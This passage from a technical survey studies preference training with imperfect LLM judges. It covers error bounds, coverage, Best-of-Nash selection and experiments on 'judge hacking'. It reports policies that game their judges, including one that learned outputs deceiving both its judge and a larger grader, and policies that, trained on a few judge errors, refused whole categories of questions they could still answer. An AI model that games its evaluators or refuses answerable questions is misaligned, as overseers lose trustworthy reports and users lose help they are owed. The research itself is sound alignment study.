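When developers draw two responses from the reference policy, exactly one of them is z about 0.2% of the time. The judge is off by 0.5 on those pairs and correct on the rest, so its average (root-mean-square) error is √(0.002 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.022. But the judge prefers z to every other response, so the Nash policy for its preferences always answers z. Under the true preferences, any other response beats that policy 75% of the time, so the policy's duality gap is 0.5.

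A test on 10,000 pairs would probably not detect the problem, because the judge's average squared error is 0.0005, about a fifth of the standard error of an estimate from that many pairs. Distinguishing this judge from a perfect one would take about a million pairs.

### Coverage

How much an average error can grow depends on how much more often the new policy gives each response than the reference policy did. Hosseini and colleagues measure this with the coverage of a policy π:

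C^π(x) = E[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π.

Coverage is 1 when π is the reference policy and higher for any other policy, so a high value means that the reference policy covers π poorly. A policy that always answers z has a coverage of 1/0.001 = 1,000. Coverage minus one is the chi-squared divergence. Like the KL divergence, it measures how much two distributions differ, but it penalises large probability ratios much more heavily.

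Write ε_avg for the judge's average error on the prompt. The judge's error in a win rate is the average of its errors on the pairs that the two policies produce. Reweighting the reference policy's pairs to match, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives

|P̂(π ≻ π') − P*(π ≻ π')| ≤ ε_avg · √(C^π · C^π').

When a policy that always answers z plays against the reference policy, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.022 × √1,000 ≈ 0.71, which is fairly close to the actual error of 0.50.

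If both policies favour responses that the reference policy rarely gives, both coverage terms are large. A guarantee against every opponent therefore uses the universal coverage C, the highest coverage of any policy. A policy that always gives the reference policy's rarest response has this coverage, so C is one divided by that response's probability under the reference policy. C is thus at least the number of possible responses.

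### Solving the judge's game over a sample

Hosseini and colleagues use these quantities to analyse selection at inference time, when the model's weights are fixed. Their first algorithm, Best-of-Nash, samples N responses from the reference policy and has the judge compare every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons for N = 64. It then uses a linear program to compute the Nash policy for the table of results and draws the answer from that policy.

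The second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, uses the same samples and comparisons but replaces the linear program with the optimistic update described earlier. It starts with equal probabilities for all N responses and returns the average of the policies from all rounds. It takes much less computation than the linear program when N is large.

For a sample of size N ≥ 4 log(2/ε_avg) · C, Hosseini and colleagues prove that

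true gap of Best-of-Nash ≤ 3 · ε_avg · C,

true gap of Nash Mirror Descent ≤ 5 · ε_avg · C.

With four equally likely responses, C is 4. If the judge's average error is 0.02, the condition requires 74 samples, and the bounds are 0.24 and 0.40. Nash Mirror Descent then needs 114 rounds. The algorithm needs fewer rounds when the judge is less accurate, because it only has to solve the judge's game about as precisely as the judge's errors justify.

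The proof starts with the response y* that does best against the selected policy under people's true preferences. If y* is among the N samples, the judge's estimate of its win rate against the policy is at most one half, because the policy is a Nash policy on the sample. The coverage inequality limits its true win rate to at most ½ + ε_avg · C.

But y* may be missing from the sample, and the judge would then never have compared it with anything. To handle this, the proof imagines a procedure that searches the sample for y* and returns another sampled response if it fails. The best opponent changes with the sample, so the proof adds up the chance of failure over all possible responses, of which there are at most C. With enough samples, the total is at most ε_avg² · C/4, which adds no more than twice that amount to the opponent's win rate. Doubling the opponent's lead over one half gives

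gap ≤ 2(ε_avg · C + ½ ε_avg² · C) ≤ 3 · ε_avg · C.

For Nash Mirror Descent, stopping before the game is fully solved can raise the opponent's win rate by as much as another ε_avg · C, which increases the factor from 3 to 5.

### No method can do much better

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that any method relying only on the judge can have a gap of at least ε_avg · C/(2√2). This lower bound is about an eighth of the upper bound for Best-of-Nash, so the two bounds grow at the same rate.

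The construction has K equally likely responses, so C = K. In its most extreme version, the judge prefers y₁ to each other response with probability ⅔ and rates all the other pairs as ties. The judge's average error is consistent with two populations, one in which everybody prefers y₁ to y₂ and one in which two thirds prefer y₂ to y₁. The judge is right about every other pair in both populations.

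A policy that gives y₁ with probability p has a gap of at least (1 − p)/3 in the first population and p/3 in the second, so for any p at least one of the gaps is 1/6 or more. With 1,000 responses, the judge's average error is 0.0005. The proof requires ε_avg to be at most √2/(3K), so it never establishes a gap above 1/6, but the earlier example shows that the judge's own Nash policy can have a larger one.

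Preferences make the problem harder than scores do. With a reward model, the best achievable loss is proportional to the model's error times the square root of one comparison policy's coverage. The preference bound grows with C rather than its square root because a misjudged pair can contain two rare responses. The bound also uses the highest coverage of any policy because the opponent can be any policy.

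### When the bound is vacuous

A duality gap can't exceed 1, so the Best-of-Nash bound is informative only if ε_avg is below 1/(3C). In the example with z, C is 1,000 and the bound is 67. The sample-size condition requires about 18,000 samples, so it is practically certain that z is among them and that the algorithm selects it.

The bound is useful only when the prompt has very few possible responses and the judge is very accurate. Even with two responses, an average error of 0.17 makes it vacuous. GPT-4o's root-mean-square error on the standard test sets discussed in an earlier section was between 0.31 and 0.39, although some of that error came from disagreement among people.

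For ordinary text, C is extremely large. A language model normally gives some tiny probability to each of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses, so the bound would need an average error below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Counting responses with the same meaning as a single response would shrink C, but the judge would then also have to treat them alike, which judges don't always do.

### Results on three datasets

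Hosseini and colleagues compared the two algorithms described earlier on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR (summarizing Reddit posts), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness), and UltraFeedback (following instructions). An eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses per prompt. The judge was a preference model of the same size, trained on comparisons.

A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared each selected response with the dataset's reference answer in both orders. If its two verdicts differed, the comparison counted as a draw, worth half a win.

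| Dataset | One random response | Highest average win rate | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

On TLDR, Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent matched the Llama model fine-tuned with DPO, and a judge with a twentieth of the parameters gave similar results.

Solving for the Nash policy added little over choosing the response with the highest average win rate against the others. In 73.8% of the samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked, that response also beat every other response head to head, so the Nash policy chose it too. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the judge choose among 64 responses.

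Another experiment compared a pairwise judge with a Bradley-Terry reward model, both built on the same four-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data. With 128 responses per HelpSteer2 prompt, selection by reward scored 64%, Best-of-Nash scored 68%, and a random response scored 47%.

Selection also beat fine-tuning when both used the same judge. With a much smaller policy, Qwen3-0.6B, Best-of-Nash scored 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent scored 52.0%. Fine-tuning with Nash-MD, an algorithm for the KL-penalised game, scored 41.5%, but it lasted only one pass through the data, so longer training might have narrowed the difference.

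These results show that selection with an imperfect judge can help, but they don't test the bound. Even with an average error of 0.02, 64 samples satisfy the sample-size condition only if C is below 3.5. The experiments also measured win rates against one reference answer, while the duality gap depends on the best opponent. And the grader was another language model, which may share some of the judge's biases.

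### A limit on N or a KL penalty

z would do much less harm to Best-of-Nash with 64 samples than it does to the judge's full Nash policy, because Best-of-Nash can give z only if z is in the sample, which happens 6.2% of the time. A KL penalty also limits how much more often the policy gives z. With a penalty weight of τ, the judge's penalised Nash policy multiplies the odds of z by e^(0.25/τ), where 0.25 is the judge's preference for z minus one half.

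The table shows how often each policy answers z and its true gap in the plain game. The last column shows what the gap would be if the judge were right that people prefer z 75% of the time.

| Restraint | Probability of z | True gap, judge wrong about z | True gap, judge right about z |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 4 | 0.4% | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| N = 64 | 6.2% | 0.031 | 0.469 |
| N = 1,000 | 63% | 0.316 | 0.184 |
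| N = 18,000 | above 99.9% | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| τ = 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.006 | 0.494 |
| τ = 0.05 | 13% | 0.065 | 0.435 |
| τ = 0.03 | 81% | 0.403 | 0.097 |
| τ = 0.01 | above 99.9% | 0.50 | below 0.001 |

The two gaps add up to 0.5 in every row. Both kinds of restraint limit the probability of a rare response whether it is good or bad, so they help only to the extent that the rare responses the judge prefers are mistakes. The change is also abrupt with a KL penalty, where lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.03 raises the probability of z from 13% to 81%.

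### Pairwise error in best-of-N selection

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study the simpler method of sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest score. They measure the scorer's quality by its pairwise error, ε_pw, the probability that it misorders two responses from the reference policy. A pair counts as half an error if the two responses tie in true score or in predicted score, but not in both.

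Pairwise error can differ greatly from squared error in the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the order unchanged, so the pairwise error stays the same while the squared error may become very large. If many responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can put them in the wrong order. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the squared error is arbitrarily small but the pairwise error stays above a fixed level.

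A response can be selected only if it is among the N sampled, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under the reference policy. Selection therefore makes any response at most N times as likely, so the scorer's error in the selected policy's win rate against the reference policy is at most N times the pairwise error, or N · ε_pw.

A small N has its own cost, because the sample may not contain anything as good as the responses of a better policy π⁺. Up to constant factors, best-of-N's win rate against the reference policy falls short of π⁺'s by at most

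N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + Σ max(0, π⁺(y) − M · π_ref(y)), where M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

The sum runs over all responses y and measures how much of π⁺'s probability falls on responses that π⁺ gives more than M times as often as the reference policy. If π⁺ always gives a response with reference probability 0.001, the sum is 1 − 0.001M, so it reaches zero only when M is 1,000. Raising N shrinks this term but increases the harm from wrong rankings, so an intermediate N is best.

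Earlier work measured squared error and average reward, and concluded that best-of-N was worse than the best possible method. Sriraman and Block prove that, for win rates, no method of choosing among the samples can guarantee a much better result than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Their result assumes that the true quality of responses follows a single ranking, which rules out cyclic preferences.

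They also propose a variant that chooses at random from the top 1/M of the samples by score, where developers have to choose M. This policy never makes a response much more than M times as common as it was, however large N becomes. With M = 64 and a million samples, it would answer z about 6.4% of the time, while best-of-N would almost always answer z.

All these error measures apply to responses to the same prompt, but many reported agreement figures combine prompts, which can be misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts, but choosing its top-scored response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

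Much of the correlation came from some prompts having better responses than others, which doesn't help a judge choose between responses to one prompt. Within prompts the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses to the test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the original responses apart.

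Direct comparisons removed most of the ties. When the judge had to choose between two responses, comparing them achieved 61% of the possible improvement, while scoring them achieved 21%. But in a stricter test that used four responses and compared every pair, comparing did worse than scoring for both judges Landesberg tried.

### From selection to training

The coverage inequality holds for any two policies, so it also applies to training. It also connects the judge's average error to its uniform error ε. If the judge is off by ε on some pair, that pair comes up in either order with a probability of at least 1/C² each. It therefore adds at least 2ε²/C² to the average squared error, so ε ≤ ε_avg · C/√2. Combined with the 2ε guarantee, this gives

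true gap ≤ √2 · ε_avg · C

for any exact Nash policy of the judge, however developers arrive at it. The constant is smaller than in the Best-of-Nash bound because this policy can draw on all responses, so there is no loss from an incomplete sample. For language models, though, C is still far too large for the bound to be useful.

The sample-size condition has no direct equivalent in training, where the policy can move towards responses outside any fixed sample. Hosseini and colleagues also analyse each prompt separately, while a training update for one prompt can change the model's responses to others. However, unlike selection, training can lead the model to often produce good responses that the reference policy would almost never produce.

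Using the coverage C^π of a particular trained policy gives a less pessimistic bound. The judge's estimate of the policy's win rate against the reference policy is off by at most ε_avg · √C^π, where ε_avg is the judge's average error. C^π is at least e^KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference policy. A divergence of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens gives a KL of 10, so C^π is at least 22,000. For the bound to guarantee a win-rate error of no more than 0.5, the judge's average error would have to be at most 0.0034.

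A KL penalty limits coverage in advance, because it caps the change in the odds between two responses at a factor of e^(1/τ). In the penalised game, the Nash policy and its best opponent therefore each have coverage of at most e^(1/τ), and the true gap is at most 2e^(1/τ) · ε_avg. With an average error of 0.022, this bound is 0.33 at τ = 0.5 but nearly 1,000 at τ = 0.1. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang and colleagues prove that a cap of this kind holds in every round of a self-play method, as long as the steps aren't too large.

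The distance between the judge's penalised Nash policy and the true one depends only on the judge's errors in comparing each possible response with responses from the true policy. Errors in comparing two responses that the true policy seldom gives therefore matter little, however large they are. But only one response in the pair has to come from the true policy, so the judge's error in comparing z with ordinary responses counts in full.

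A direct penalty on coverage restrains rare responses much more strongly than a KL penalty alone. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both penalties have weight β, training can make a response at most 1 + 1/β times as likely as it was before, compared with e^(1/β) times under KL alone. At β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

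Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose the reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other responses each have a probability of 0.0005. One is excellent, worth 1, and the other is worthless, as are all the remaining responses. There is a 14% chance that 1,000 comparisons include neither of the two rare responses. With no data on either, the reward model may then rate the worthless one as excellent.

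If the reward model wrongly guesses that the rare response is good, a policy with only a KL penalty at β = 0.05 gives that worthless response 96% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.02. With the chi-squared penalty added, the policy gives it only 0.5% of the time and nearly always gives the decent response, which raises the average to 0.50. If the guess is correct, the average is 0.98 with the KL penalty alone and still 0.50 with both penalties.

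## Experiments on what trained models take from their judges' errors

The bounds limit how much harm a judge's errors could do. Measuring the actual harm requires knowing which responses are really better, which nobody knows for most prompts. Most controlled studies therefore use questions with a single correct answer, such as school mathematics and trivia, and a judge that accepts or rejects one answer at a time. The policy trains only on the judge's verdicts. Researchers afterwards use a withheld answer key to check whether the policy has learned to answer correctly or only to win acceptance. Training that raises the judge's approval without raising true quality is called judge hacking.

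### From single answers to pairs

A judge that accepts or rejects single answers also implies a preference between any two of them. It prefers an accepted answer to a rejected one and otherwise declares a tie. If true preferences favour correct answers in the same way, then

P*(π ≻ π') = ½ + ½ (accuracy of π − accuracy of π').

The best opponent is always correct, so the duality gap of π is simply its error rate, 1 − accuracy. In the judge's version of the game, the pass rate, or share of answers the judge accepts, takes the place of accuracy. As long as the judge would accept some answer to every question, the judged gap is 1 − pass rate. Subtracting one from the other gives

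true gap − judged gap = pass rate − accuracy.

The left-hand side is at most 2ε by the earlier bound, so these studies also give a lower limit on the judge's uniform error. For example, if a policy is right half the time but passes the judge 90% of the time, ε is at least 0.2.

Unlike a judge that assesses one answer, a judge that compares two has to choose even when both are right or both are wrong. If 70% of answers are right, this happens in 58% of random pairs, and the judge then has to choose on some basis other than correctness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Judge hacking developed faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one, because the judge preferred solutions for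 reasons other than correctness.

Liu and colleagues, whose pairwise reward for GRPO was described earlier, also tried both kinds of judge. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ground truth and trained smaller judges to imitate it. In the single-answer experiments, judges that answered without reasoning gave the policy higher and higher scores while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. Training with a pairwise judge that agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90% of pairs led to the same severe reward hacking.

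One policy was trained with a pairwise judge that reasoned before answering and agreed with the large model on 95% of pairs. The large model also rated this policy highly, but only after the policy had learned to produce outputs that deceived both the judge and the large model. The policy has only eight billion parameters, yet it scored 90.8% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where another LLM judges the answers. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4%. An LLM's ratings are therefore a poor substitute for known correct answers in experiments of this kind.

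Pairwise training also removes one warning sign, a suspicious rise in average reward. When the reward is a response's win rate against others from the same policy, the average is always one half. Liu and colleagues had to compare the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, to see any change. This evidence suggests that the single-answer studies don't exaggerate the risk for pairwise judges, although only two experiments bear directly on the comparison.

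### A higher pass rate with the same accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems from GSM8K and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

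Two kinds of mistake determine the difference between pass rate and accuracy. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate is accuracy · (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) · FPR, so

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) · FPR − accuracy · FNR.

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of right ones. The difference was therefore

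0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51.

After training, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers in the mildest of the three runs, which raised the difference to about 0.72. The average over the three runs was 0.735. Almost all of the increase came from the false-positive rate, because the number of wrong answers hardly changed.

The pairs that trained the policy help to explain this. Suppose the two answers in a pair are independent of each other, both in whether they are correct and in whether the judge accepts them, with the rates from before training. About 70% of the pairs then consist of two wrong answers, one of which the judge accepted. Another 27% favour a right answer over a wrong one, and only 2% do the reverse. On a test set that pairs right answers with wrong ones, this judge would therefore choose correctly in 93% of the pairs it could tell apart. Yet most of its training labels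 only record which of two wrong answers looked better. The real share of pairs with two wrong answers was probably higher still, because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key and left everything else the same, accuracy rose by about 0.03 and the difference between pass rate and accuracy stayed flat, so the inflation came from the judge. With the larger Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, however, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

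The size of the effect also depends partly on the set-up. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. Because a pass rate can't exceed 1, the difference between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy, so it must be small for a policy that is usually right. When the model could reason in writing, its accuracy was 0.84 and the difference after training was only 0.086, but the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. A capable model trained on easy questions may therefore show little judge hacking overall, even if the judge accepts most of its remaining wrong answers.

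In terms of the preference game, the judged gap fell from 0.28 to 0.06 while the true gap stayed at about 0.80. The judge's uniform error must therefore be at least 0.37, which makes the 2ε bound very weak. Under the same independence assumption, the judge's average error on pairs from the starting policy is about 0.36, so the coverage inequality permits an error of at least that size in the judge's estimate of the trained policy's win rate over the starting policy. The judge estimated this win rate at 61%, when the true value was just under 50%. Both bounds hold, but they are too loose to have predicted this overestimate of about eleven points.

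### Better judges and shallower hacking

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the judge and the policy separately. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, their accuracies on 200 held-out GSM8K problems were 0.33 and 0.61, respectively. The judges came from four model families and ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution and answered "Yes" or "No" without writing out reasoning. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty.

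Averaged over runs, accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any of the twelve combinations of policy and judge. Acceptance rose in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded it. The table shows eight of them.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.37 |
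| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.65 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.97 |

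AUC is a pairwise measure, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The depth of hacking is the rise in the false-positive rate by steps 101 to 150, as a share of the largest possible rise. For the 1.5B policy with the Qwen2.5-7B judge, for example, the rate rose from 0.22 to 0.54, which is 41% of the way to 1.

Training with the weakest judges made the policies less accurate. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, the judged gap fell from 0.38 to zero while the true gap rose from 0.67 to 0.98. By the end, the judge accepted every answer, though only 2% were correct.

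Accuracy might have stayed flat because the training recipe wouldn't have worked with any reward. Wang checked this by rewarding the policies for correct answers instead. On 500 problems, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.096. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, which is indistinguishable from zero. This supports attributing the larger policy's failure to improve to the judges, but not the smaller one's. Even for the larger policy, the contrast is modest, since its accuracy peaked 0.034 above its starting value with the Qwen2.5-7B judge. The control also consisted of only two runs.

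These accuracies come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The results are more favourable for randomly sampled answers. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on sampled answers had risen by 0.23, while its greedy accuracy had hardly changed. Wang attributes this to the policy concentrating on answers that were already its most likely ones, and the same thing happened with correct answers as the reward. In the preference game, however, a policy's win rate is an average over sampled answers, so by that standard the early training did help. In most combinations, the accuracy of the sampled training answers later fell again.

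Judges with higher AUC tended to be harder to hack. Across the twelve combinations, the rank correlation between depth and the judge's AUC was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge also had a lower depth. Across families, size was a poor predictor of depth. Judges with seven or eight billion parameters had depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy.

Hacking might instead depend on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's, but one planned comparison counts against this. The 0.5B policy and 3B judge differed more in ability than the 1.5B policy and 7B judge, yet the 0.5B policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations of policy and judge are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The combinations also share policies and judges, which makes the interval around −0.69 too narrow, and they all come from one task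 and one training recipe.

The bounds are consistent with the direction of this result, since a smaller judging error gives a smaller bound on the loss. But they couldn't have predicted the ranking, because every judge in the table accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones. Each therefore has a uniform error of 1 in the right-or-wrong game, which makes the guarantee equally uninformative for all of them.

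A larger model's accuracy can rise before it falls. In the single-answer experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy started slightly below 67% accuracy and peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% when the reward came from an answer key. Its accuracy then declined while the judge's reward kept rising, much as in the earlier gibberish example. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies, the policy hacked it sooner.

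Liu and colleagues likewise found that larger non-reasoning judges delayed hacking and allowed a higher peak, but every policy trained with such a judge was hacking it by the end of training. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

### Errors about one answer and errors about a category

A policy could memorise the mistakes its judge rewards, or learn a general rule from them that it applies to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, distinguished these possibilities in 814 training runs. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The grader's verdict therefore amounts to a preference between the answer and "I don't know", so the set-up is fairly close to pairwise judging.

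Each run trained a model on 750 questions and tested it on about as many new ones. The graders included an answer key, five LLM judges roughly the same size as the trained models, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose mistakes Yue and Vance set by hand.

One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had learned which wrong answers the grader would accept. On new questions, it accepted 35% to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance. Real judges showed nearly the same pattern. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

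A grader's knowledge of individual answers doesn't carry over to new questions either. Training with the answer key or with Claude Sonnet as the grader corrected only about one answer in a hundred on those questions. Lenient judges still did some harm, because a policy whose answers are nearly always accepted gains nothing by saying "I don't know". Llama trained with one such judge gave 18 wrong answers per hundred new questions, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key.

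To train a more cautious policy, Yue and Vance raised the score an answer needed for acceptance. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The judges then rejected many right answers, and every judge was especially likely to do so when the question was about the capital of a state that no longer exists.

Before training, Llama could correctly name the capitals of 187 former states from a list by Yue and Vance. Its training data contained only twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected eleven of them. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals, including Rome for the Roman Empire and Belgrade for Yugoslavia, but still answered nearly every question about present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals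 it had refused to name, so training had stopped it from giving answers it could still produce.

To test whether the twelve verdicts were responsible, they copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only those twelve. This grader was lenient, accepting as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused to name 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all twelve capitals were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. The three runs with the capitals accepted gave 0%, 1% and 13%, and the three with them rejected gave 79%, 93% and 100%.

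With a stricter grader, rejecting four of the twelve was enough to raise refusals from 31% to 85%. Four labels are about half a percent of the training set. Counting a judge's mistakes is therefore a poor way to predict their effect. A few mistakes with something recognisable in common can teach the policy a rule, while many unrelated mistakes leave little trace on new questions. Yue and Vance compared different errors by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions:

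| Error | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| A strict judge's own rejections of right answers | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers to certain types of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

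A trained policy picks up a judge's errors most when they can be predicted from the question or from the form of the policy's own answer. One such error is verbosity bias, a preference for long answers.

The policies also learned to refuse almost every question in a category when the judge rejected only some of the correct answers. The OLMo-2-13B judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with this judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. If the policy can't predict which capitals within a category the judge will accept, answering questions about former states gets an average reward of 0.16 and refusing gets 0.5, so the best choice is to refuse them all. For present-day states, answering gets 0.54, so the best choice is to answer every time. When the judge's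 rejection rate is near one half, an error of a few percentage points can therefore determine whether the policy answers or refuses a whole category, much as it determined which response the unpenalised Nash policy gave. These runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2, but it was too weak to prevent the refusals.

Ordinary monitoring would not have detected any of this. In the experiment with the lenient grader, Llama said "I don't know" to 8% of test questions when the grader accepted the twelve capitals and to 6% when it rejected them. Llama's reward according to the answer key differed by less than three points out of a hundred between the two cases.

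The bounds don't account for this kind of damage. They assume the policy is close to the judge's Nash policy on every prompt, so a mistake on one prompt can only affect that prompt. But a language model carries what it learns from one prompt to another. After training with strict judges, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capital questions that its own judge would have accepted. The judge made no error on those questions, and the policy did badly even by the judge's standard. The loss therefore belongs to the part of the bound that measures unfinished training, though more rounds on the same 750 questions might not remove it.

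The Llama policies trained with strict judges also refused many questions about which country a place is in. In a test on 2,569 new questions, they refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had reliably answered correctly, while policies trained on the answer key refused 3%. Policies trained with random rejections, which made them equally cautious overall, refused 42%, so roughly half of the loss came from strictness and the rest from which answers the judges rejected. Capitals and countries are both categories of short factual questions, though. Yue and Vance tried one other task, on refusals, but the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category there, so they couldn't test whether such patterns spread in open-ended writing.

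### Votes among judges that share errors

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces errors only where most of the judges are usually right. If five judges each make a mistake 30% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. But if each judge is wrong 80% of the time on one category of question, voting raises the error rate for that category to 94%, even if the judges' errors within it are independent.

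Yue and Vance tested a majority vote of five judges, adjusted to accept 35% of answers overall. The vote distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did, but it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state capitals, depending on the policy. The trained policies refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. The judges came from five different developers, but when one of four judges rejected a correct answer to this set of questions, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

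The vote's strictness was part of the problem, since a more lenient version would have rejected only two or four of the twelve. The lenient version may do less harm, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

A stricter rule against false acceptances is to accept an answer only if every judge accepts it. Zhou applied this rule to judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Before training, the three judges unanimously accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers. After the policy had trained only on its own verdicts, they accepted 55%, although two of the three judges were not used in the training. Language models in general are evidently more likely to accept the new mistakes.

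Shared errors explain only some of this failure. After training, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, but judges with the same individual error rates and independent errors would still have unanimously accepted about 497. The panel failed mainly because each judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

When Zhou trained against the panel and rewarded only answers that every judge accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that had no role in the reward, also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. This fits the earlier result that no algorithm can remove an error that all its sources share.

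### Gains measured by the training judge

Most preference training has no correct answers to check against, so developers often measure progress with another LLM judge, or even with the one used in training. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) used the training judge to evaluate Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a method that aims at the Nash policy through repeated rounds of comparison. The experiments date from 2024, so the models are old, but the paper reports its weaknesses unusually fully.

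In each of three rounds, the policy wrote five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o rated them alongside one of its own on a scale from 0 to 6. The policy then trained with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings differed enough, usually by at least two points. To measure progress, GPT-4o compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's own on 805 prompts from the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of similar length.

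| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 35.5% | 31.7% | 2,237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 48.3% | 45.3% | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 5.5% | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 18.5% | 18.4% | 7,506 |

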